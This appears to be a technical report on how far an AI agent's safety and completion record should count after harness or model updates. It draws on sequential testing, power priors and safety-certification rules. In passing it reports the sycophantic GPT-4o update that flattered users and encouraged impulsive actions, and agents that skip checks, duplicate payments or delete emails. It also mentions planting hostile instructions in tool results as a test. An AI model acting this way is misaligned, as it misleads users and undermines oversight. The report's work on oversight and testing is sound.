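On average, this test needs about 500 tasks if the rate has fallen to 93% and 400 if it hasn't, compared with about 820 for a fixed-size test. Any single test may run longer. All three numbers are below 1,740 because they are based on the assumption that the old rate is known exactly, which is risky when the mix of tasks can change.

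*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix engineers have caught bugs and performance losses by using sequential methods to compare groups of live users in canary tests, where randomly chosen users get the new software first. These methods let the engineers monitor a test continuously and have it stop automatically while keeping the false-alarm rate fixed.

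Bhardwaj applied Wald's test to AI agents and added a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that justify neither a pass nor a fail. The test cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. However, every run passed, so the test stopped at the same early point each time. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints", which summarize features of each run such as its steps and token use. This comparison detected behavioral differences with 86% power, while comparing pass rates detected none. Since Bhardwaj hadn't introduced any faults, the differences may have been harmless, so the result doesn't establish that fingerprints catch regressions.

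### How companies release changes

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes live tests at Cursor, which makes a coding editor. Cursor gives different users different versions of the harness and measures the "keep rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after set periods. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of whether they are satisfied, which they probably are if they move on to the next feature but not if they paste in an error message. Cursor tracks tool errors separately for each tool and model, because an error rate that is normal for one model may indicate a fault with another. In one test, a more expensive model for summarizing context made a negligible difference, so Cursor dropped the idea.

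A harmful change can also do well in live tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o passed offline tests and did well with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it over two days in April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no pre-release test for this behavior, and users' approval was a poor way to detect a model that was too eager to please them. Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then took about 24 hours to roll back the update fully. This update changed the model, but a harness change judged by user ratings could go wrong in the same way.

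After the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, Anthropic announced several controls:

- It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.
- It will keep removing prompt lines one at a time to measure the effect of each.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence will go through a soak period (a set time under observation before wider release), more tests and a gradual rollout.
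- More of its staff will use the exact public build.

The broad tests are meant to catch the fault that Anthropic missed with its word limit. But reliably detecting a 3-point drop takes about 900 tasks per model at a 13% flip rate. Testing 50 prompt lines this way would take about 45,000 runs per model, and even if all the lines were harmless, two or three would look harmful by chance. Removing single lines is therefore more practical for investigating a suspected fault than for checking every release.

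The prompt tests would not have caught the caching bug, which affected only sessions resumed after an hour. A gradual rollout might have caught it if Anthropic had compared resumed sessions separately. The lower reasoning effort was a deliberate trade-off, so more testing helps little unless the tests' margin reflects what users would accept.

### Delayed harm, rare tasks and spillovers

Some harm appears only after a rollout has finished, such as a security hole that an agent introduces and nobody finds for weeks. If half of such faults are found within 30 days, at a steady rate, a two-day stage reveals less than 5% of them. Longer soak periods help, as do measures from outside the test. Zhang and Esposito, for example, checked their reviewers' scores against support tickets and found that complaints about interviews had fallen by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

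Rare tasks may not occur at all during an early stage of a rollout. If one request in 5,000 is a payroll correction, there is a 71% chance that a group of 1,740 tasks contains none, so a team has to add such tasks to its test suite.

A rollout also tests all the changes in a release together. OpenAI believes that several parts of its GPT-4o update looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination, and Anthropic's word limit caused damage alongside other prompt changes. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) argues that adding one block of instructions to a prompt requires retesting the behavior of all the existing blocks. With 20 blocks there are 190 pairs that might interfere, so the paper recommends testing a sample. To separate the effects of two changes, a team can run four versions (neither change, each one alone, and both). Detecting an interaction takes about four times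 as many runs in total as detecting an effect of the same size from a single change.

Finally, comparing groups of users assumes that one user's agent doesn't affect another's. Suppose a new retry rule floods a shared database with requests. Agents on the old version slow down too, both groups get worse, and the comparison shows little or no difference. Assigning whole teams or companies to one version keeps most of these effects within a group, but tasks from the same team tend to succeed or fail together. If each team contributes m tasks with a correlation of r between them, the required sample grows by a factor of

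1 + (m − 1)r.

If each team contributes 200 tasks and outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 1,740 to about 19,000 tasks per group. The comparison still misses harm to people outside both groups, such as strangers who receive an agent's unwanted emails.

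## How much of an old record counts after a change

Early in a rollout, the new version of an agent has a short record, while the old version may have thousands of logged tasks. An operator can keep the old record in full, reset it (ignore it when assessing the new version), or discount it (count it at a fraction of its size).

Suppose the old configuration succeeded on 990 of 1,000 tasks and the new one has succeeded on 45 of its first 50. The new configuration's estimated success rate is 98.5% with the full old record, 95.4% if old tasks count at one tenth, and 88.5% if the old record is discarded. An operator who requires 95% would approve the new configuration under the first two policies and reject it under the third.

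### Where the three estimates come from

All three estimates start from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is before any results come in. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution with the average

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

This is the beta-binomial update. The uniform prior counts as one extra success and one extra failure. A reset uses only the new results and gives an estimate of 46/52, or 88.5%. Keeping the old record adds its 990 successes and 10 failures, which raises the estimate to 1,036/1,052, or 98.5%.

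Discounting uses the power prior, a method from Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*. If the true success rate is p, the probability of the old results is proportional to p^990 × (1 − p)^10. The power prior raises this expression to a power a between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1 it becomes p^99 × (1 − p), the same as for a record of 99 successes and one failure. The estimate is then

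(1 + 990a + 45) / (2 + 1,000a + 50),

which is 145/152, or 95.4%. Setting a to 1 keeps the old record and setting it to 0 resets it.

| Policy | Old tasks counted | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1,000 | 98.5% | 98% to 99% |
| Discount to one tenth | 100 | 95.4% | 92% to 98% |
| Reset | 0 | 88.5% | 79% to 96% |

Using the full record gives the narrowest interval but is hard to justify here, because if the success rate were still 99%, the chance of five or more failures in 50 tasks would be about 1 in 7,000. The old record outweighs these 50 tasks only because it is twenty times as long.

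Medical statisticians add patients from earlier studies to a new trial using the power prior. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* reports that the main criticism of the method is that it is hard to choose how much weight to give the earlier patients. One response is to repeat the analysis at several weights, as *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does, and see whether the conclusion changes.

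### What a weight of one tenth assumes

The old record can't supply its own weight, because it contains no information about how similar the new configuration is. That is a judgment about the change. An operator can make it more concrete by asking how far updates of this kind usually move the success rate. *ANPP* (2024) describes a mathematical link between the weight and the variation in true rates from one data set to another. As a rough approximation, if updates typically shift the rate by τ (one standard deviation), n old tasks with success rate p deserve a weight of

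a = 1 / (1 + nτ² / [p(1 − p)]).

For the 1,000 old tasks in the example, a typical shift in the success rate of 0.1 percentage points gives a weight of 0.91, a shift of 1 point gives 0.09, and a shift of 3 points gives 0.01. So counting the old record at one tenth is about right if updates usually move the success rate by 1 point.

Each old task should also get a smaller weight as the record gets longer. If updates typically shift the rate by one percentage point, even an unlimited old record is worth only about 99 tasks on the new configuration, because more old data can't reduce uncertainty about the update's effect. A fixed rule of counting old tasks at 10% would treat a million old tasks as 100,000 new ones.

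### Letting early results change the weight

The new results can also help set the weight. One approach is to choose the weight that makes those results most probable. In the example, the probability of exactly 45 successes in 50 is 0.04% with the full record, 1% with a weight of one tenth and 2% after a reset. It peaks at about 7% with a weight near 0.01. At that weight, the old record counts as about ten tasks, and the estimate is 90%.

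*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets the weight of the old data to the probability that the old and new rates are equivalent. The user has to decide how close the rates must be to count as equivalent, and the weight depends heavily on that choice. In the example, a margin of 5 points gives a weight of about 0.09, while a margin of 2 points gives less than 0.01.

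A third approach, the normalized power prior, estimates the old record's weight together with the success rate. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds that this method can discount an old record completely but can never count it in full, even when old and new results agree. *ANPP* adds that with enough data, any discrepancy between them pushes the weight to zero. Losing the old data matters less at that point, because the new record is usually long enough to be used alone.

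Fifty tasks can expose a large decline, but they can't confirm that two configurations are alike. If the new configuration had solved 49 of 50, that result would have had a probability of 31% with the old record counted in full and 30% with it counted at one tenth, so it wouldn't help in choosing between those two weights. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* reports that borrowing old data typically can't make a test more sensitive if the chance of a false positive must stay below a strict limit. An operator who wants a firm cap on the risk of approving a bad update therefore gains little from the old record.

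### Rare harms and short clean runs

When harms are rare, a short trial usually shows none. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of about 3/n, where n is the number of independent tasks. This is because the chance of seeing no harm in n tasks, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when the harm rate p is about 3/n. The upper bound is therefore about 1% after 300 harmless tasks, but about 6% after only 50.

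Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that an update raised the harm rate from 0.1% to 1% of tasks. Fifty tasks in a row would all be harmless 95% of the time if the rate hadn't changed and 61% of the time if it had. Such a run should lower the operator's estimate only from 10% to 6.6%. A run of 300 harmless tasks should lower it to 0.7%.

The choice of policy matters even more for estimating harm than for estimating success. If 1,000 harmless tasks came before the update and 50 after it, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.3% if the old tasks count fully, 2% if they count at one tenth and 6% if they are discarded. The new results can do little to correct a badly chosen weight, because they don't differ from the old record until someone has been harmed.

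A small chance of a very bad update can also dominate the overall risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of certified airliner models, 90% of which have an accident probability of one in ten million per flight and 10% of which have a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, nearly all of it from the bad models.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

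Engineers of safety-critical software have studied this problem because they often replace a system that has a long record with a new one they believe is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider cases where the job and the operating conditions stay the same, such as replacing the protection system of a nuclear plant. They assume that the tests are independent and representative of real use, and that the new system passes all of them.

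The assessor states only two beliefs. One is a bound on the old system's failure rate, such as 99% confidence that it fails on at most 0.1% of demands. An agent would need to complete about 4,600 tasks without a failure to support that bound. The other is a degree of confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues consider every prior that fits these beliefs and report the worst result, a method known as conservative Bayesian inference.

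Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is

1 − (c − α)(1 − b),

where b is the bound on the old system (0.001) and α is the doubt about that bound (0.01). With c = 0.9 this comes to 11.1%, which is 111 times the old bound. The 10% doubt has such a large effect because the assessor has set no limit on how much worse the new system could be, so in the worst case it always fails.

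| Tests passed, with no failures | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

Ten clean tests help a lot because a system that nearly always fails wouldn't pass them, but they still leave the worst case at five times the old bound when c is 0.9. Further testing brings the worst case down to 0.1% but never below it, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that. Littlewood and colleagues get past this floor by adding a belief that the old system may have no faults. That belief can be reasonable for a simple protection system, but it is hard to imagine holding it about an AI agent.

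They also warn against taking the beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one and updating them as usual, which amounts to keeping the old record. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is 0.1%. After 10,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the usual update gives an expected rate of 0.008%, while the worst case is 0.014%. The usual update is based on the assumption that if the old system was bad, the new one is equally bad and would probably have failed a test. But the new system might be a partly improved version of a bad one, good enough to pass the tests but still worse than the updated estimate.

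Justifying a value for c is the hard part in practice. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no assessor who had put a number on it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest using the history of similar changes, including how often fixes made things worse. That history isn't encouraging for harness updates, since Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant upward trend in pass rates across 35 releases of Qwen Code. An operator would therefore need specific evidence to claim 90% confidence that the next release is no worse.

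Salako and colleagues still think a full reset is often too strict. They argue that small changes rarely cause a drastic loss of reliability, and they criticize IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, for accepting past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. But in an example applying their own method to self-driving cars, a longer clean record in the old setting reduces the testing needed in the new one only up to roughly 500 million miles, and then increases it. This happens because an extremely long clean record suggests that the old setting was exceptionally safe, and the assessor's beliefs don't rule out that the new one is worse in exactly that case.

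Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence from one setting counts in another. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. This is close to counting each winter scenario as a tenth of a summer one, but the result depends on the beliefs they assumed, including 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They also kept the car's software fixed and left software updates to future work.

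### How far ahead a clean record reaches

An operator may care less about the exact harm rate than about whether the agent will get through the next month without harm. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) define the confidence horizon as how much further a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. They start from a prior probability that the system will never cause a mishap and assume the worst about everything else. The horizon grows as the system runs without a mishap.

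The amount of future operation that a record supports is a multiple of past operation. For 95% confidence of no mishap, a prior probability of 92% allows five times as much future operation as the system has already completed, a prior of 82% allows an equal amount, and a prior of 50% allows a fifth as much. After 10,000 harmless tasks, these priors allow 50,000, 10,000 and 2,000 more tasks, respectively. Past operation helps, but most of the difference comes from what the assessor believed at the start.

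A system with a growing user base also reaches the horizon sooner. If the number of vehicles in service rises steadily from zero, a horizon of five times past operation lasts about 1.45 times as long as the system has already been running. A staged rollout of an agent would have the same effect.

Few people would claim a 92% chance that an AI agent never does harm. Bishop and colleagues allow a weaker belief, that the mishap rate is below some tiny bound, as long as a rate at that bound would add little risk over the period ahead. A bound of one mishap per million tasks, for example, would add at most about 1% risk over 10,000 tasks. The method applies only to a record with no mishaps, and the confidence built from that record no longer holds after a single mishap.

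The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. For products with frequent upgrades, it applies only between one upgrade and the next, unless the developer can convincingly show that each change did not make the system less safe. Bishop and colleagues write that the old record could then be used for the new version, and any error would understate the new version's safety. This is consistent with Littlewood and colleagues' warning as long as the new version has no results of its own. Once the new version starts to build a clean record, simply adding that record to the old one can overstate its safety.

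## Which harness changes should reset the record

How much an old record should count depends on how much the change matters. A team that decides this release by release has an interest in finding its own updates harmless, and choosing a rule in advance reduces that temptation. Under a strict rule, any change to the configuration resets the record. Under a measurement rule, the record stands unless tests show that the agent behaves differently. Under a new-harm rule, the operator resets the record if the change lets the agent do damage it couldn't do before, or removes a check that used to stop it.

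### The case for and against each rule

A good argument for the strict rule is that people are bad at telling which changes are harmless. Anthropic's 25-word limit between tool calls looked like a matter of style, and weeks of internal testing found no problem with it. The strict rule also leaves no decision to the people who want to ship the update.

A rule that resets the record after every change discards old evidence, although Salako and colleagues argue that small changes rarely cause a drastic loss of reliability. It also gives operators a reason to postpone security fixes, because their agents would lose their permissions after any update. Operators can't follow the rule completely either, because a provider may replace a model's weights without telling them.

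The measurement rule concerns what the operator cares about, which the size of a change predicts poorly. In Liu and Han's tests on hard tasks, replacing the entire harness flipped no more outcomes than an ordinary rerun. But in Li's tests, a seemingly harmless notice that a protective layer would check before any retry led GPT-6 Sol to duplicate more payments and other actions.

The rule needs to define "tests show". It is defensible only if it requires a non-inferiority test, since a team could otherwise keep its record by running too few tests to detect a decline. Even then, the rule covers only the behavior that the tests elicit. An agent with a new payment tool may pass every old test as before if none of them involves a payment.

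The new-harm rule is meant to close that gap. Before a release, the operator can compare the old and new tools, logins, network access, filters and approval rules to look for damage that wasn't possible before. This doesn't require running any tasks.

However, an agent can do more harm without gaining any power. Summer Yue's agent could already delete emails when it lost her instruction, so an update that summarized the history earlier could have caused the same damage with the same tools. The rule also depends on someone judging the change correctly, which is difficult when a vendor doesn't publish it. If "possible" includes anything a model might decide to do after a reworded prompt, every change makes some new harm possible and the rule becomes the strict one. The rule works only if it refers to limits that software or people enforce.

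### Frequent releases and rare harms

With T tasks and R releases a week, the strict rule never lets a record grow beyond about T/R tasks. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the harm rate after a clean run therefore never falls below about

3R/T.

An agent that handles 700 tasks and gets ten releases a week can't demonstrate a harm rate below about 4%, however well it behaves. At 70,000 tasks a week, the lowest rate it can demonstrate is 0.04%. A vendor that pools results from many customers might therefore be able to tolerate the strict rule, but most individual customers could not.

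By contrast, the measurement rule resets the record too rarely. Suppose 2% of updates introduce a new harm that occurs in one task per thousand, and a team tests each update on 500 tasks. The tests will miss such a harm 61% of the time. With 50 updates a year, there is about a 46% chance that at least one harmful update goes undetected, and an operator following the rule would then keep trusting the whole old record.

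Operators can ease the dilemma by updating less often. If the agent with 700 tasks a week changes version once a month, the strict rule's floor drops from about 4% to 0.1%. However, each monthly change combines about 43 releases, which makes faults harder to trace, and urgent fixes still need to be installed sooner. Some hosted products may not let customers stay on an old version.

The new-harm rule helps if few releases change the agent's powers or the checks on them. If one release in twenty does, then at ten releases a week the record resets every two weeks, and the floor for the same agent is about 0.2%. The other nineteen releases still need testing because they can make existing harms more frequent.

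### What established safety rules require

The closest legal and engineering precedent for an agent's operating record is the "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, lets a device's history replace some of the evidence about how its makers developed it. As Salako and colleagues read the standard, the system and its conditions of use must be identical, which is close to the strict rule. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, including:

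- failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
- recorded hours in use
- firmware revision records
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable

Many agent logs would fail on the first item alone, because they don't distinguish an unfinished task from a damaging one. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a draft that engineers circulated on a mailing list, explains that the use must be comparable because past failures predict future ones only if the record is truthful and the future use matches the recorded use in its relevant statistical properties. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* notes that even a good history can't replace the requirements on how a system behaves when it detects a fault.

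ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, is less strict about change. According to the SAFE Consortium (2014), the manufacturer must analyze every change to the component's design, implementation, configuration or calibration data, and environment. A change after the recorded period doesn't automatically cancel the credit, but the manufacturer must show that the component's status remains valid. The credit covers only the component, so a carmaker that puts a proven part into a new vehicle must still test the integration and validate the whole vehicle.

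At the highest safety level, the standard requires a component to run for 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident. This is the rule of three at 70% confidence instead of 95%, which replaces 3/n with 1.2/n. A manufacturer with too little data can get provisional credit under a limit three times as lenient. If an incident then occurs, the manufacturer must meet the full limit or prove that it has found and removed the cause. For an agent with a target of one harmful task per thousand, the full standard would require 1,200 tasks without harm and the provisional one 400. These details come from the first edition of the standard, which ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) has since replaced.

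US aviation rules classify changes by their effect. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, current to August 2026, a change is minor only if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can let a manufacturer make minor changes by an agreed method before submitting any data. For a major change, the applicant must supply supporting data and show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules.

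The FAA also asks whether a change is "significant". A significant change must usually meet the latest standards, not just those behind the original certificate. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA's *AC 21.101-1B* (2016) gives the example of moving an airplane from land to water operation. Removing an approval gate is similar, because the agent's old harm rate was measured with a reviewer in place. However, these rules determine which design evidence a manufacturer must produce and don't cover how to count past flights.

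Medical-device regulation deals most directly with frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how makers of AI-enabled devices can get a series of future changes approved at once. The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for testing them against preset acceptance criteria, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce the listed changes without a new application for each. Missing an acceptance criterion is a deviation from the plan, and a significant change outside the plan probably requires a new application. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the three parts. It is guidance and doesn't itself bind manufacturers.

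The EU AI Act also exempts changes that the provider planned for. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. A system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment, according to the Commission's *Recital 128* page. But *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy institute CERRE, notes that the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

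These rules won't apply to most agents soon, if at all. They cover high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, and CERRE reports that recent amendments delay compliance until late 2027 or 2028. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, gives July 27, 2026 as the date the amendments enter into force. General-purpose agents outside the high-risk rules also have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against.

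Future guidance may still affect how companies classify harness updates. CERRE proposes sorting changes into four groups: changes to the model, to the surrounding system (such as tools, agent scaffolding and prompts that unlock new capabilities), to filters and other safeguards, and to human oversight. A provider could then trigger a new assessment without changing the model. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to the series, but CERRE identifies a loophole that favors companies. The provider decides how broadly to write its first assessment, and a broad one makes many later changes count as "foreseen".

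An agent's operator could write its own change plan. The plan might allow changes to prompts, context rules and reasoning effort if the new version passes a completion test with a 2-point margin and does no harm in 3,000 sandbox tasks. It would not cover weaker filters, weaker approval rules, or new tools that can pay, send or delete. After any of those changes, the agent would need human approval again until it passed tests of the new actions. Someone other than the release team would have to approve the plan to avoid the loophole that CERRE describes.

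### Separate records for completion, harm and cost

US aviation law classifies a design change in several ways. A change that may make an airplane louder is an "acoustical change" as well as a minor or major one, and the law has further categories for emissions and fuel efficiency. A manufacturer may therefore have to provide new evidence about noise for a change that hardly affects airworthiness.

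Agents need the same separation between cost, completion and harm records because one change can improve completion and worsen harm, and because each measure needs a different number of tasks. If the cost per task has a standard deviation as large as its average, 100 tasks are enough to estimate the average to within about 20%. Measuring completion usually takes hundreds or thousands of tasks, and measuring rare harms takes more. A combined record would either make operators wait for harm data before using a new cost figure, or let them rely on a harm rate from a test only long enough to measure cost.

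The main objection to keeping separate records for completion, harm and cost is that the three are connected. A task that fails halfway can leave a customer charged for an order that never ships, and an agent can become cheaper by skipping the checks that prevented damage. Operators might also cite whichever record the latest update didn't reset. These problems justify attaching conditions to the records, but not combining them. Each permission should name every record it depends on. For example, permission to merge code without review needs valid evidence of both correct completion and low harm, so resetting either record should suspend it. A team that wants to reset only one record should have to explain why the change can't have affected the others.

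### Eight changes compared

The strict rule resets all three records for every change below, so the table compares only the other two rules. Under the measurement rule, "keep" means the new version has passed a test against a margin.

| Change | Records affected | Measurement rule | New-harm rule | Test that could restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a status message | Completion and cost, sometimes harm, if the model reads it | Keep | Keep | Both versions on the standard tasks |
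| New read-only tool | Completion and cost; harm if it exposes secrets or outside text | Keep | Keep, unless it opens a route for leaks or attacks | Secrets and hostile instructions planted in the tool's results |
| New payment tool | Mainly harm | Keep if payment tests pass | Reset harm wherever the agent can pay | Sandbox payments with timeouts and wrong recipients, then a low spending cap |
| Lower default effort | Completion and cost, perhaps harm | Reset completion if the loss exceeds the margin | Keep | Both effort levels on the same tasks, with a count of skipped checks |
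| Looser filter | Mainly harm | Keep if harm tests pass | Reset harm for newly allowed work | Sandbox replay of requests the old filter blocked |
| Tighter filter | Mainly completion | Reset completion if the loss exceeds the margin | Keep, unless blocks pass work to another model or strand it halfway | Replay of legitimate tasks, including blocks midway |
| More retries | All three | Reset any record that gets worse | Reset harm for actions that do damage when repeated | Artificial timeouts, with a count of duplicates |
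| Removing an approval gate | Harm and completion | Keep if a shadow trial passes | Reset harm | Shadow trial, then removal for low-value actions first |

The measurement rule is weakest for the payment tool, the looser filter and the missing gate, because the old record contains no relevant outcomes for them. Lower effort is the hardest case for the new-harm rule, because the agent gains no power but may check less of its work. A sensible policy would use the new-harm rule to decide when to reset the harm record, and margin tests for completion and cost. It would also run harm tests even on releases that appear to change nothing important.

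Read-only tools can be riskier than they sound. If an agent can already email customers, giving it a tool that reads salary files means it could leak those files. A tool that opens web pages lets strangers add instructions to the model's input. The operator therefore has to judge a new tool together with the agent's existing tools. If the agent already has twenty, adding one creates twenty new pairs.

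Retries can be less risky than the table implies. If the payment service uses idempotency keys to ignore repeated requests, the operator can keep the harm record.

### Small changes that add up

Aviation has a rule against splitting a large change into small ones. In the FAA's example, an applicant wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5% after earlier increases of 3% and 4%. The FAA assesses the proposal as an increase of about 12%, because neither earlier change led the applicant to meet newer standards. Applicants who plan a series of changes must also declare them all at the start.

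For completion and cost, each release should be compared with the last version that earned the permission through its own tests. The old record should also count for less after each update. If an agent has a 99% success rate and each update independently shifts that rate by about one percentage point, even an unlimited old record is worth only 99 tasks after one update and about 10 after ten.

An agent's powers can also accumulate across changes. Suppose an operator adds a tool in June that reads customer files and another in August that posts to a public website. Neither is alarming alone, but together they let the agent publish private data. A reviewer who compares August's configuration only with July's would see just the posting tool. Comparing it with the originally approved configuration would reveal both.

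The FDA uses a fixed comparison of this kind. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one that has a change plan, it must use the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A changed version can become the point of comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application. An operator could likewise move its baseline only after a full evaluation, no matter how many routine updates it makes in between.

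### Rolling back to an old version

If an operator restores the exact configuration that produced an old record, that record should count almost in full, even under the strict rule. But it is hard to tell whether the restoration is exact. The old harness may now call a newer model under the same name, or connect to an outside tool server that has added functions. It may also read notes and summaries that the newer harness wrote.

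When manufacturers first certify a removable change to an aircraft, the FAA advises them to write removal instructions and establish the rules for the restored aircraft. Otherwise, removing the change may itself be a significant change. A team that relies on rollback should likewise test it before the release, including on sessions that began under the new version.

A version name isn't enough to identify a restored configuration. The FAA warns that very different aircraft can share a model name, because naming is a business decision. It requires applicants to start from one unique configuration. An operator could tie the record and the permission to a fingerprint computed from all the logged parts, such as the model, prompts, tool definitions, filters and approval rules. If the fingerprint didn't match, the harness would return to stricter approval. The fingerprint would still miss changes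 that a provider hides, so the operator should rerun some standard tasks and compare token counts and tool calls as well as results.

A rollback after an incident is also evidence about the next update. Suppose an operator has seen 19 good updates and then a bad one. With a uniform prior, its estimated chance that the next update will be bad rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. The restored version keeps its clean record, but the next release deserves less initial trust than the one that was rolled back.

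### A change to one kind of task

Suppose an agent has handled 5,000 tasks without harm, 100 of them payroll corrections, and an update then changes only the payroll tool. It is better to reset the record for payroll alone and keep it for the other work, where the upper bound on the harm rate stays at about 0.06%. Resetting everything would discard 4,900 relevant tasks, while keeping everything would count success on other work as evidence that the changed payroll tool is reliable.

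If the agent completed sixty payroll corrections in a sandbox without causing harm, that bound would fall to about 5%. Since payroll is 2% of the work, harm there would then affect at most about 0.1% of all tasks. Even if that overall rate looks acceptable, an employee whose pay is at stake could still face a 5% risk, so the operator should set a separate risk limit for payroll tasks.

Splitting the record is fair only if the change doesn't affect the rest of the agent's work. The FAA lets unaffected parts of an aircraft keep their original certification basis, but the applicant must justify treating them as unaffected. This is easier to justify for an agent if the harness loads the new payroll instructions only when a payroll task begins. A paragraph in the system prompt or a new entry in a permanent tool list reaches the model on every task, so the operator should also test a random sample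 of other work.

Updating one system can also affect the reliability of another. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital's surgical-risk software gets a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A separate ward alarm uses those risk scores to set its thresholds, and it may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. An operator whose agents pass work to each other would have to test the receiving agents too, even if their configurations and records show no change.
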